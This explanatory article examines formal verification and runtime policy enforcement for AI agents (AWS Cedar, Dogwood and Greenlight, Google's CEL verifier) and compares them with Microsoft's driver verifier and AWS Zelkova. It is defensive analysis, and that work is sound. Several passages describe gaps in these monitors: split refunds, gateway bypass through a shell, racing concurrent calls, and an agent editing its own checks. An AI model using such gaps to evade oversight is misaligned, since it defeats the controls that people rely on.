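| Dogwood (AWS) | August 2026 | Each tool call in the light of earlier ones |
| CEL verifier (Google) | August 2026 | The text of a policy |
| Greenlight (AWS) | Preview from 1 December 2026 | Draft rules, and then each tool call |

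### From answers to actions

AWS (2024) announced Automated Reasoning checks as a way to prevent factual errors in language models' answers. Mike Miller, a product director at AWS, explained the process in PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI's Hallucinations*. The customer supplies rules that count as true, such as an insurer's policy on claims. The service converts these rules from ordinary language into a mathematical model and checks the language model's answers against it.

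PYMNTS recalls a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a traveller that he could buy a ticket at full price and claim a bereavement discount later. The airline refused to pay, and the traveller sued and won. Suppose the airline's rule was that a discount requires a request before travel:

discount ⇒ requested_before_travel

The chatbot's answer translates to *discount* ∧ ¬*requested_before_travel*. A solver finds that this contradicts the rule, so the check would flag the answer before the traveller saw it.

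AWS announced the service's general availability in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), claiming "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. This figure is a best case, and it could mean either the share of correct answers that the service recognises or the share of accepted answers that are correct, which can be very different. Solvers rarely make mistakes, so most of the remaining errors probably come from translating rules and answers into logic. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy. One of the new workflows improves a policy using tests that the customer has written in ordinary language.

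These checks cover only what a model writes, so an agent could describe the refund policy correctly and then issue a refund that the policy forbids. AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, has a feature called Policy that checks tool calls instead. The calls pass through a gateway, which allows or denies each one based on the company's policies, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Amazon claims that this takes milliseconds. AWS says that once a company has attached a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no policy allows.

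### A refund limit in Cedar

AgentCore policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language AWS developed for specifying who may do what. According to AWS's documentation, customers can write Cedar themselves or describe a rule in English, which the service translates into Cedar and validates.

In VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt-level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore*, an AWS executive gave the example of a customer-service agent that may refund up to $100 but must pass the customer to a person for anything higher. Marc Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, published a similar policy with a limit of $500. A simplified version for the $100 rule would be:

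```
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when {
  principal.username == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

The *principal* is whoever makes the request, the *action* is the operation, and the *resource* is the gateway that handles it. The *context* holds the arguments of the call.

Suppose the agent proposes a $180 refund. The gateway intercepts the call and gives Cedar the agent's identity and the call's arguments. The permit does not apply because 180 is greater than 100. No other policy allows the call, so the gateway denies it and the refund tool never receives it. Brooker points out that no prompt or memory can bypass a policy enforced at the gateway. As with PocketFlow, the guarantee covers only calls that go through the gateway.

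A translation of the $100 rule can be valid Cedar and still be wrong. The company wants to allow refunds *up to* $100, so the rule needs "≤". Brooker's policy uses "<", so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The units can also be wrong, because if the refund tool counts in cents, the number 100 means one dollar.

The policy also covers only half of the original rule, because Cedar can answer "allow" or "deny" but cannot pass a customer to a person. VentureBeat describes the aim as redirecting the agent to reconsider after a refusal. A good agent will then call a handover tool, but an agent that apologises and ends the conversation breaks no Cedar policy, even though the company wanted a person to deal with the request. The handover is a liveness property, which a monitor cannot enforce just by blocking calls.

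### Why Cedar policies are easy to analyse

A company with many tools will have many policies, and somebody who reads them one at a time may miss how they combine. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does. For permits P₁ to Pₘ and forbids F₁ to Fₙ, a request *r* gets through under this condition:

allow(r) ⇔ (P₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Pₘ(r)) ∧ ¬(F₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Fₙ(r))

To verify the refund limit, one can use a solver to search for a request from the refund agent that meets this condition and has an amount above 100. If the policy above is the only one, the amount would have to be both at most 100 and more than 100, so no such request exists and the limit holds.

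Suppose a colleague then adds a permit that lets the agent use every customer-service tool. The refund policy has not changed, but the solver can now return a counterexample, such as a refund of $101, because the new permit allows it. The company could fix this by adding a rule that forbids the agent to refund more than $100. A forbid overrides every permit, so the limit would still hold if colleagues added more permits later.

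This analysis is practical because a Cedar condition has no loops and concerns a single request, so a whole set of policies becomes one finite formula about the fields of that request. In a general programming language, a loop might run any number of times, and somebody would have to find an invariant before a verifier could prove anything about it. Cedar also has no memory. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that the same request always gets the same answer, regardless of what happened before or the order in which the policies ran. AWS gives a similar reason for choosing Cedar, arguing that the approach can scale only if policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

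Permission to call a tool may still be too coarse. In an AWS example, an agent has permission to use a tool that queries a clinical database, but that permission does not determine which patients' records the query may return. AWS has released a separate project, TOLAP, to control access to individual objects.

### Dogwood and the cost of memory

The refund agent can get around its limit by issuing two $90 refunds to the same customer. Cedar checks each call separately and allows both. Many rules that companies want, including the email agent's approval rule, are about sequences of actions.

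Dogwood extends Cedar with conditions on earlier tool calls and their results. A condition can test whether an event happened within a period, count such events, count distinct values, or add up amounts. For example, a rule could add a new refund to everything the agent has paid the same customer that day and deny the call if the total exceeds $100. InfoQ reports that AgentCore Policy already supports Dogwood, and that every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy.

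A policy that caps a running total can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. AWS illustrates this with three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 each and a cap of $5,000. If the policy adds up *completed* transfers, the total is zero when each call arrives, so all three pass and $6,000 leaves the account. If it adds up *requested* transfers, the third request brings the total to $6,000 and the policy denies it. A test that makes the transfers one after another would not reveal the difference.

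A larger drawback, which AWS acknowledges, is that Cedar's automated reasoning tools do not work on conditions about the past. A company that adds such conditions can no longer formally analyse the policy set, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The tools that made Cedar attractive therefore cannot analyse some of the rules that companies need most for agents.

Dogwood also adds to what must be trusted, because its decisions depend on the history. According to InfoQ, the project warns that timestamps must be trustworthy, events authenticated, storage durable, and each customer's history kept separate. If a refund is missing from the log, the total will be too low. AWS presents the interpreter it released in August as a way to explore the language, and advises against using it for authorisation in production. AWS plans to add liveness rules, which could in principle cover the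 handover to a person.

### How Greenlight prepares a rule

Many companies still have a person approve each of an agent's actions. Shawn Bice, who leads AWS's automated reasoning group, argues that this does not scale. In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, he gave the example of an airline that makes 100,000 booking changes a day, where a one percent error rate could strand 1,000 passengers. AWS proposes Greenlight as an alternative. The company's AI and automated reasoning research teams worked on it together for 18 months, according to Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026).

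Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes the process in the most detail. Greenlight first denies the agent all tools and network destinations, and the team then opens the connections the agent needs. For the refund agent, these might be an order lookup, the refund tool and a tool for handing over to a person.

A language model then drafts rules from material the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls. It can also use AWS Context, which builds a graph of relationships from a company's databases, documents, emails and chat messages, according to The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security*. The model might draft the $100 limit from a refund manual. If the logs show that the agent always looks up an order before refunding it, the model might propose that as a rule, even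 though nobody had written it down. But logs are a risky source, because if the agent has routinely paid refunds without checking that the goods came back, the model may treat this as normal practice.

Automated reasoning then compares the draft rules with one another. In InfoCom's *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026), Bice mentions conflicts between the rules of different departments, such as legal and finance. Suppose legal requires an immediate refund for any faulty product, while finance wants a person to approve every refund above $100. The rules conflict for a faulty product that costs $150. Greenlight can point out the conflict, but people have to decide which rule takes priority.

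Greenlight also searches for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. For example, the refund agent may have no permission to read card details but be able to run a sales report that contains them. Someone checking permissions one tool at a time could easily miss this.

Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Greenlight then deploys the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. The sandbox matters for agents with a shell, because their commands can bypass a gateway. Both enforce the rules outside the agent's own software, so the agent cannot change them. Later, the team can supply records of recent activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for people to review.

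### Replaying recorded calls

A replay applies a proposed rule to calls that an agent has already made and lists those that the rule would have blocked. Suppose the refund agent's log contains these refunds, and the team is considering three versions of the limit:

| Recorded refund | Amount < 100 | Amount ≤ 100 | Daily total per customer ≤ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
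| $100 | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| $180 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| $90, then $90 to the same customer that day | both allowed | both allowed | second blocked |

The replay quickly reveals the fault in the first version, because the blocked calls include a legitimate $100 refund. Yu and colleagues found their reversed rule about overdue bills in the same way. No one needed to read the formal rule to notice either mistake.

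The second version, like the one-way 24-hour rule, is too permissive, so its fault does not appear among the blocked calls. To find a split refund, the team would also have to read the allowed calls, which may number in the thousands. If no agent has yet tried to split a refund, the log does not contain one. A solver can construct a forbidden request that nobody has made, but somebody must first specify that split refunds are forbidden.

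A replay also doesn't reliably show what the agent would do after a blocked call. If the gateway had blocked the $180 refund, the agent might have transferred the customer, given up, or tried two smaller refunds. The later calls in the recording were made after the refund had succeeded.

AgentCore Policy has a related feature for live traffic. According to AWS, in LOG_ONLY mode the policy engine records whether it would have allowed each call but does not enforce the decision. A company can run a new policy in this mode before switching to ENFORCE. Unlike a replay, this tests the policy on what the agent does under its current prompt and model, but harmful calls go through in the meantime.

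### What a Greenlight proof covers

Bice gives the example of an airline agent that must never leave a passenger stranded. Greenlight translates such a rule into mathematics and checks the combinations of tool calls the agent could make. If a combination breaks the rule, Greenlight returns it as a counterexample. If none does, Bice regards this as a mathematical proof that the agent stays within its limits.

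He cautions, as Computertrends reports, that the proof applies only to the policies and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled. In the airline example, somebody has to define "stranded" and decide whether it includes a passenger whose new flight leaves two days later. The proof also depends on correct tool contracts. If the model assumes that every booking succeeds, an agent that cancels one flight before booking another may still leave a passenger with neither.

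AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, went further in his conference speech, saying that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*. It is plausible that an agent can't break a rule in calls that the enforcement software checks. But misinterpretation is still possible, because a language model drafts the rules and can misread the manual.

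Cedar's analysis covers one request at a time and does not work for Dogwood's conditions on the past. A proof about all combinations of calls needs another method, such as a model checker, and a description of how each call changes the state of the world. Bice does not explain in either interview which method Greenlight uses or where that description comes from. AWS describes Strands Box as powered by Dogwood, so at least some of the rules it enforces may be ones that Cedar's tools cannot analyse. A customer would want to know which rules Greenlight has proved for every sequence of calls and which it only enforces one call at a time.

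Garman justified the product by calculating that an agent that makes an error in 0.1 percent of steps has only about a 35 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The chance is closer to 37 percent (0.999^1000) if errors are independent and a single one ruins the task. But Greenlight can prevent only errors that break a rule. It would not stop an agent from refunding $60 when it owes the customer $80, for example, because the refund is within the $100 limit. If half of the errors broke a rule, and the agent recovered each time Greenlight blocked one, the error rate per step would fall to 0.05 percent and the chance of success would rise to about 61 percent.

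Bice is more modest about Greenlight, which he calls one tool among several. He says AWS shares responsibility for safety with its customers, who choose the rules. He declined to give Computertrends a general estimate of the time and money needed to turn a company's policies into rules, although AWS cites minutes or hours in its announcement.

### Customers and independent tests

Most of the companies associated with Greenlight plan to use it. Delta Air Lines intends to verify that its agents follow airline policy. LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks, and to record the reason for each decision. ITWeb lists 16 companies that are "looking to use" the service, several of them consultancies that build systems for other firms. UA.News' *AWS launches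 Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*, which relays a report by Fortune, describes some of the same companies as considering it. According to ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight*, AWS has not published prices.

Automated Reasoning checks have been available for longer and have customers. HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* describes their use at Amazon's logistics business and at the carmaker Lucid Motors, which worked with the consultancy PwC. Lucid reportedly cut the time for a financial forecast from weeks to less than a minute. This figure is for the whole forecasting system, and checking the output is unlikely to have made it faster. The figure also does not measure how many errors the checks caught.

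The accuracy claims also come from AWS. TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'* quotes the company's statement that Greenlight's accuracy means customers can trust agents with high-stakes tasks, but includes no measurement of that accuracy. The other coverage of the launch does not include a test by an outside group either, which is unsurprising because the service had only just entered preview. Winston and colleagues tried AWS's earlier translation tool on the airline policy, but they adjusted the final constraints by hand, so their results do not measure the tool's performance alone.

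In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues that customers who get their infrastructure, agent software and security controls from one provider still need an independent way to test whether the controls work. She also expects more difficulty outside AWS, since large companies run agents on several clouds and platforms. Bice told InfoCom that Greenlight is not limited to AWS's own environment. Each agent's calls would still have to pass through one of Greenlight's two enforcement points.

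### Google's verifier for policy text

The Common Expression Language (CEL) is a small language for writing conditions. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of computers, lets administrators write CEL policies about which changes to accept. In August 2026, Google's *Securing the agentic era* introduced a verifier that translates CEL into constraints for Z3. Google is concerned that AI agents, which now write and revise such policies, may produce one that passes the existing tests but fails on other inputs.

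One of its examples is about network ports, the numbers that direct traffic to the right program on a computer. An engineer assumes that every request will use either a low port or a high one, and writes:

request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80

The symbol || means "or". A validity check tests whether a condition is true for every possible input. Z3 does not try the numbers one by one. It looks for a port that makes the condition false, which means satisfying the opposite:

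port ≤ 1024 ∧ port > 80

The verifier reports a violation with port 81 as the counterexample. Every port from 81 to 1024 would do as well, 944 in all.

An engineer who believes that there are only low and high ports will probably test a few of each, such as 22, 80, 1025 and 8080. The condition is true for all four, even though 80 and 1025 are at its limits. Random tests are not reliable either. Port numbers run from 0 to 65,535, so a random one falls in the gap between 80 and 1025 about 1.4 percent of the time, and a hundred random tests have a 23 percent chance of missing it.

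The engineer still has to decide what to do about port 81. Changing 1024 to 80 would make the condition valid, because every number is either above 80 or not. But if Kubernetes used this condition to decide which requests to accept, it would then accept every request. Validity is therefore the wrong test for a rule that is supposed to refuse some requests, though it is useful for checking that a set of cases covers every possibility.

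Another check compares two versions of a policy. Suppose a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an agent rewrites it more briefly:

is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443

CEL applies && ("and") before ||, so the production requirement now covers only port 80:

| Environment | Port | Original rule | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 80 | true | true |
| Production | 443 | true | true |
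| Other | 80 | false | false |
| Other | 443 | false | true |

The verifier finds the last row. This check uses the old policy as the specification, so it needs no separate one and is well suited to rewrites by an agent. However, any mistake in the old policy carries over to the new one.

For new policies, the engineer can write invariants, each with assumptions and an assertion. In Google's example, a program may enter production only if the requester is an administrator or has approval. The invariant is:

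¬approved ∧ ¬admin ⇒ ¬allowed

The policy's first rule accepts any program with special privileges that is bound for production, before any check for approval or administrator status. The verifier returns an example of such a request, made without approval by a user who belongs to no groups. If the engineer deletes the first rule, this request reaches the final line of the policy, which refuses everything else.

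Google claims that the verifier produces no false positives, so every violation it reports is a real, reproducible bug. To avoid false positives, it reports "Inconclusive" when a possible problem depends on a custom function that it has no model for. This spares developers false alarms, but the verifier may give few definite answers about a policy that relies heavily on custom functions. The claim also doesn't cover missed faults. For nested lists and similar structures, the verifier searches only to a depth that the user sets, and a bounded search generally cannot rule out faults beyond its limit. Google's phrase "mathematical certainty across the infinite spectrum of inputs" therefore fits simple conditions on numbers better than policies with deeply nested data. The announcement gives no error rates and mentions no customers, but the project accepts bug reports and code contributions,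 so outsiders can test the claims.

Google suggests running the verifier automatically on each change an AI agent proposes. As in Moon and Varshney's pipeline, the agent should not be able to edit the rules its work has to satisfy, because adding a single impossible assumption, such as a port that is both above 1024 and below 80, would make an invariant hold for any policy.

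## Device drivers and cloud access rules: how verification became routine before

Help Net Security points out that Greenlight applies to agents the kind of reasoning AWS already uses on its customers' access rules. Those access checks run at very large scale, and few of the people who depend on them know any logic. Microsoft earlier did something similar for device drivers. Both companies took years to get from research to everyday use, and Microsoft has since withdrawn its tool.

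### The driver interface and its rules

A device driver is a program that lets an operating system work with hardware, such as a mouse or a disk. Microsoft relies on hardware makers to write many of the drivers for Windows, but these drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the system, where one mistake can crash the whole computer. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) cites research in which drivers accounted for 85 percent of crashes in Windows XP.

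A driver calls functions that the kernel provides, which together form an application programming interface (API). A compiler can check that each call has the right number and type of arguments, but many rules depend on what the driver did earlier. For example, a spinlock prevents two parts of the system from changing the same data at once, and a driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing it. A driver that releases the same lock twice in a row still compiles.

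Microsoft Research began the SLAM project in early 2000 to check such rules automatically, according to Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier*. Engineers write each rule as a small state machine, in a language that resembles C. In simplified form, the spinlock rule is:

| Current state | Driver acquires the lock | Driver releases the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | becomes locked | error |
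| Locked | error | becomes unlocked |

The rule doesn't mention any particular driver, so it applies to every driver that uses spinlocks. It also requires very little of a driver. Ball and colleagues wanted to know whether a driver called the kernel properly, not whether it did its job, such as moving the mouse pointer. They could check only safety properties, so they couldn't check that a driver eventually completes every request.

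### A substitute for Windows

A driver and the kernel call each other's functions, so to analyse a driver by itself, Microsoft's engineers wrote a simplified substitute for Windows by hand. One part, the harness, calls the driver as the kernel would. The other consists of stubs, short stand-ins for the kernel functions.

A stub does none of the real work. For example, the stub for a function that allocates a hardware resource returns either "success" or "insufficient resources", and the analysis follows both possibilities at every call. Ball and colleagues call this model hostile to the driver because it can make any such call fail. Ordinary tests seldom reach the code that handles these failures.

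Microsoft distributed the 24,536-line driver for the parallel port, an old type of printer connection, as a sample for other developers. If a user pulled a laptop out of its docking station while Windows was closing the port, the driver could notify the kernel twice that it had finished the same request. After the first notification, the kernel may give the request's memory to another part of the system, so the second can do serious damage. The new tool found this fault, which code reviews and extensive testing had missed.

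### Learning from a false alarm

A driver with thousands of lines has far too many possible states to examine one by one. SLAM therefore builds a simplified copy that keeps every branch and loop but has only true-or-false variables. At first, these variables track only what the rule mentions. Suppose a driver contains this code, and copying the data doesn't change *x*:

```
if (x > 0) acquire(lock);
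copy_data();
if (x > 0) release(lock);
```

The first simplified copy has one variable, which records whether the lock is held. It doesn't track *x*, so each test can come out true or false. SLAM searches the copy and finds a path that skips the first line but runs the third, releasing a lock that the driver never acquired.

Before reporting an error, SLAM checks whether the real program could follow this path. That would require:

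¬(x > 0) ∧ (x > 0)

No value of *x* satisfies this formula, so the alarm is false. SLAM uses the contradiction to improve the copy, adding a second variable for whether *x* is greater than 0. Both tests must now agree, so the driver either acquires and releases the lock or does neither, and the search finds no error.

A proof that the simplified copy contains no error also holds for the original code, within the model of Windows, because the copy includes every path the driver can take and more. This method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement.

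The loop may never finish, since each improvement can lead to another false alarm. If it runs out of time or memory, the last alarm is still a false one (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010, *SLAM2*). On Windows drivers, it nearly always finished. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) reports a definite result in over 96 percent of checks.

### From 60 rules to 470

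Microsoft's Windows division formed a team in 2002 to turn SLAM into a product, the Static Driver Verifier. A developer had to give it only the driver's build script. The tool checked the driver against a set of ready-made rules and displayed any violation as a path through the driver's source code. Microsoft kept version 1.3 internal and released version 2.0 with Windows 7 in 2009, nine years after the research began.

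Much of that time went into the rules, and the first 60 or so took more than three years. The team started from suggestions in the Windows documentation, ran each draft rule on real drivers, and took the results to the people who knew the code. Kernel experts often disagreed about fine points of the rules for power management and for plugging in devices. Ball and colleagues traced nearly all false alarms to the rules or to the hand-written model of Windows, and very few to the analysis engine. In 2006, they called it an open question how to write rules for all the other driver interfaces in Windows.

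A senior manager complained that "it takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." In 2007, the team wrote guidelines and taught two software engineers with no background in verification to use them. Ball, Levin and Rajamani report that every summer intern who followed wrote rules that found real bugs. Verification experts wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in version 2.0. By 2011, there were over 470 rules.

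The false-alarm rate fell as the rules improved. Windows had an older driver interface and a newer one that hides more of the detail:

| | 2006 paper | Version 2.0 (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the older interface | over 60 | 74 |
| Rules for the newer interface | over 40 | 94 |
| Reports that were real bugs, older interface | 82% (53 of 65) | 90% |
| Reports that were real bugs, newer interface | 67% (12 of 18) | 98% |

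The 2006 figure for the older interface covers only the 65 of 206 reports that the team had investigated. The newer interface probably did better in 2009 partly because its designers worked with the rule writers. When a rule was awkward to express, they tried to change the interface.

While developing Windows 7, Microsoft ran the verifier late in the cycle, after all its other tools, and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. This is good evidence that the verifier caught faults that testing had missed. However, the evidence comes from the tool's developers and concerns drivers that Microsoft wrote or distributed as samples. Ball, Levin and Rajamani had no reliable data on drivers from other companies.

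### Microsoft retires the verifier

Microsoft no longer supports the Static Driver Verifier, and its development kits for Windows 24H2 and later do not include it. Microsoft's documentation page *Static Driver Verifier Concepts* points users who still want the tool to a development kit from October 2023.

Its replacement is CodeQL, which treats source code as a database that developers can search for particular patterns. In general, a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a proof that no path breaks a rule. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* gives practical reasons for the change: a dedicated team at GitHub maintains CodeQL, outside developers can contribute queries, and it works on a wider range of driver projects. Microsoft also acknowledged that CodeQL could not yet match the old tool's checks.

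CodeQL cannot read the old rules directly, so someone has to rewrite each one as a query. Microsoft said it planned to port more of them. Companies that write agent rules in one vendor's policy language similarly risk having to rewrite them if they change tools.

When Microsoft announced on a driver developers' forum that it was withdrawing the verifier, some developers were not sorry. One replied that running it had become "very problematic", and another that Microsoft had neglected it until it was barely usable. These are the views of a few people, but they suggest that the tool had stopped being routine before Microsoft withdrew it.

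Microsoft still requires developers to analyse drivers, but no longer with the verifier. It used to require results from the verifier or an older analysis tool before it certified drivers for Windows Server. It now requires CodeQL for both server and desktop systems, and developers must fix certain violations before a driver can pass. Microsoft updated the requirement again in 2025, as Eze (2025) reported in *Announcing Updated Static Analysis Requirement for Windows Driver Certification*.

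### Comparing access policies

AWS customers store files in containers called buckets and write policies that determine who can read those files. As in Cedar, AWS grants a request if at least one policy statement allows it and none denies it.

AWS built an analysis tool, Zelkova, that translates these policies into constraints for SMT solvers. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate it with two policies for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y allows everyone to read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. The two policies give these results:

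| Request | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| A student reads the exam | allowed | allowed |
| A student reads the answers | denied | denied |
| An assistant reads the answers | allowed | allowed |
| A student reads the class roster | denied | allowed |
| A stranger reads the answers | denied | allowed |

A lecturer who tested only the first three requests would think that the policies were equivalent. Zelkova compares them on every possible request by asking whether one policy permits at least as much as the other. For a request *r*, X is no more permissive than Y if:

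∀r : X(r) ⇒ Y(r)

This is true for the two course policies. The reverse, Y(r) ⇒ X(r), is false, and a solver can return the stranger's request as a counterexample.

The same comparison can check a security requirement. A customer writes a second policy that allows the most access anyone should have, and Zelkova checks whether the real policy allows anything more, so the customer doesn't need a separate specification language. The text matching in these policies makes the comparison very hard in the worst case, but Backes and colleagues found that 99 percent of real questions took less than 160 milliseconds.

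### Questions that need no specification

Most customers will not write a requirement for each bucket, even in a language they already know. AWS therefore chose to check, on every customer's behalf, whether each bucket is open to the public.

To answer this question automatically, AWS needed an exact definition of "public". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that the definition could not depend on extra information from the customer, because AWS wanted S3 Block Public Access to work with one click. The tool treats the accounts, networks and users that a policy names as trusted. If the policy grants access to anyone else, it is public. Policy Y is public because it grants access to everyone. Internet addresses are harder to judge because a policy may list a large range of them, and counting each one as a separate trusted party can make the policy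 look public.

The definition does not cover whether a policy names the right parties. If an administrator mistypes an account number and gives a stranger access to the payroll, the policy is still not public, so the check passes.

IAM Access Analyzer, a related AWS service, can expose that kind of mistake. According to the talk *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, it reverses the usual order of verification by first working out what a policy permits and then having the customer decide whether each kind of access is intended. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes the service's engine, which reduces a long policy to a few positive statements of who can reach a resource. For the payroll, a finding might name an outside account that can read the files, which even an administrator who would never write a formula can see is wrong.

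The person must still read the findings and judge them correctly. But the service can start without a specification, and they can answer each finding with a yes or a no.

The number of queries grew quickly. Backes and colleagues reported many millions of calls to Zelkova a day, and the talk *Zelkova* reported over a billion solver queries a day five years after launch. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* gives a similar number for all of AWS's solver use, including on code and hardware. These figures show that AWS runs the analysis continuously and cheaply. But a single policy can generate many queries, and the figures don't measure how many users the analysis has, how many mistakes it has caught or how many leaks it has prevented.

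AWS treats a bucket as public if the solver runs out of time, so a new solver version that is slower on one policy could lock legitimate users out of their files. To reduce this risk, AWS runs several solvers on each question, including older versions, and uses the first answer it gets.

### Four conditions, and how agents compare

The two cases had several circumstances in common:

| Condition | Device drivers | Cloud access |
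|---|---|---|
| One stable interface with many users | The Windows driver API | The AWS policy language |
| Specialists write the rules once | Ready-made rules for calling the kernel | A fixed definition of "public" |
| Checking is automatic | The developer supplies a build script | The customer switches the service on |
| Engineers can act on the results | A path through the driver's code | A statement of who has access |

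**A stable interface.** Agents only partly meet this condition. There are more tool interfaces than driver interfaces, and they change more often. A rule about one company's booking tool is useless for another company's refund tool. The parts that agent systems share are better candidates for a stable interface. These include the framework's dispatch loop, the gateway's policy language, and common tools for email and files.

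Microsoft and AWS also controlled the interfaces they analysed. Amani, Ryzhyk and colleagues argue in *Static Analysis of Device Drivers* that the way operating systems organise drivers makes some properties impossible to verify, and that better verification tools alone cannot solve this. Agent developers can likewise design their tools to make rules easier to check. Suppose the email agent's Send tool required the number of an approval record, and the gateway looked up the recipient, text and answer in that record. Checking a single call would then enforce a rule that otherwise requires checking the whole trace. A company that buys its email tool from a vendor would have to build a wrapper to do this and block direct access to the original tool.

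The hardest condition for agents to meet is having **rules that specialists write once**. No driver developer wants to release a lock twice, and few companies want their private files to be public, so one rule suits nearly everyone. But a refund limit is specific to one company, and Delta's policies for its agents would need changes to suit another airline.

Conditions are better in some industries. Many mortgage lenders, for example, presumably have to follow the same government rules, so one careful translation of those rules could work for all of them, much as one spinlock rule worked for thousands of drivers.

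The interns' success suggests that non-specialists can write rules. But the interns had guidelines and could test each rule on many existing drivers, while a company with a new agent has few recorded calls to test its rules on.

AWS's reversal may transfer to agents better than its fixed question. A service could list what an agent's permissions allow, with findings such as "this agent can refund any amount without approval", and ask the owner whether each is intended. This is practical for Cedar policies, which apply to one request at a time. Sequences of calls produce many more combinations to summarise, and the list could be so long that the owner might never reach the finding about two $90 refunds.

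Once the rules exist, runtime monitors can check an agent's actions against them automatically. Proofs made in advance are harder to automate because they need a model of the agent's tools. Microsoft's engineers only had to model their own kernel, and they reused that model for every driver. Zelkova can work mainly from the policy text, since the policy determines which requests AWS allows. An agent's tools are harder to model because they may reach a reservation system, a payment provider and a staff directory, all under different owners.

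Hostile stubs would be an easy starting point. If the stub for a booking tool can fail, a verifier will find the path that strands the passenger in Bice's airline example. But stubs that are too simple raise false alarms. Ball and colleagues had this problem when their model left out a connection between two kernel calls. Similarly, if a lookup stub can return a different booking date each time it is called, the verifier may warn about a path that no real booking could follow.

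**Results that engineers can use.** Agent tools that check policies and workflows already produce results that engineers can easily use. Port 81 in Google's example is as easy to understand as a path through a driver. Violations at run time are harder to act on. A driver's developer can correct the faulty line, and the same path will not fail again. When a monitor blocks an agent's call, there may be no faulty line to correct, because a language model generated the call. The developer can change the prompt or remove a tool, but cannot be sure that the model won't make the same call again.

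Microsoft could also make outside developers run the checks because it controlled driver certification. A company that buys an agent could set a similar condition in its contract, but it would then need to keep the rules and the tool models up to date. Microsoft eventually stopped doing this for its verifier, even though its rules covered interfaces that many developers shared.

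## How a specification is written and comes to be trusted

Microsoft took years to get its driver rules right, even with kernel experts to consult. A company that writes rules for an agent usually has no such experts. Many finance departments have some form of the rule "a manager must approve large payments." Before a solver can check a payment against this rule, somebody has to turn the sentence into a formula and establish that the formula matches what the company wants.

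### What the sentence leaves open

The sentence doesn't specify an amount, whether approval must come before the payment, whether managers can approve their own payments, or whether one approval can cover a batch. A translator who settles these points without asking is making decisions about company policy.

Suppose the company decides that "large" means $10,000 or more and that a manager must approve each payment in advance. In the notation of the email rule, the specification is:

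∀p : Pay. p.amount ≥ 10,000 ⇒ ∃a : Approve. a ≺ p ∧ a.id = p.id ∧ Manager(a.by) ∧ a.result = yes

Here *id* is the payment's number and *a.by* is the person who answered the request.

Published policies have similar gaps. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how AWS's Automated Reasoning checks turn policy documents into logic. One test document was Ryanair's refund policy, which offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway qualify. The policy is also unclear about what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it.

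The same policy appears to contradict itself. It begins with a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions later. AWS's service translated the two passages separately:

flight_operated ∧ ¬travelled ⇒ ¬refund

denied_boarding ⇒ refund

If the airline denies a passenger boarding and the flight leaves, the passenger gets no refund under the first rule but does get one under the second. The service classed a question about such a passenger as "Impossible" and returned both rules. Most people would read the later passage as an exception, but in logic somebody has to add ¬denied_boarding to the left side of the first rule, and a similar condition for every other exception. Catala, a programming language for statutes, has built-in support for general rules with exceptions.

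### Who writes the formula

An expert can write each rule by hand, as Microsoft's verification specialists did for the first 60 driver rules. This gives the most control over the wording, but few people know both temporal logic and a company's payment procedures.

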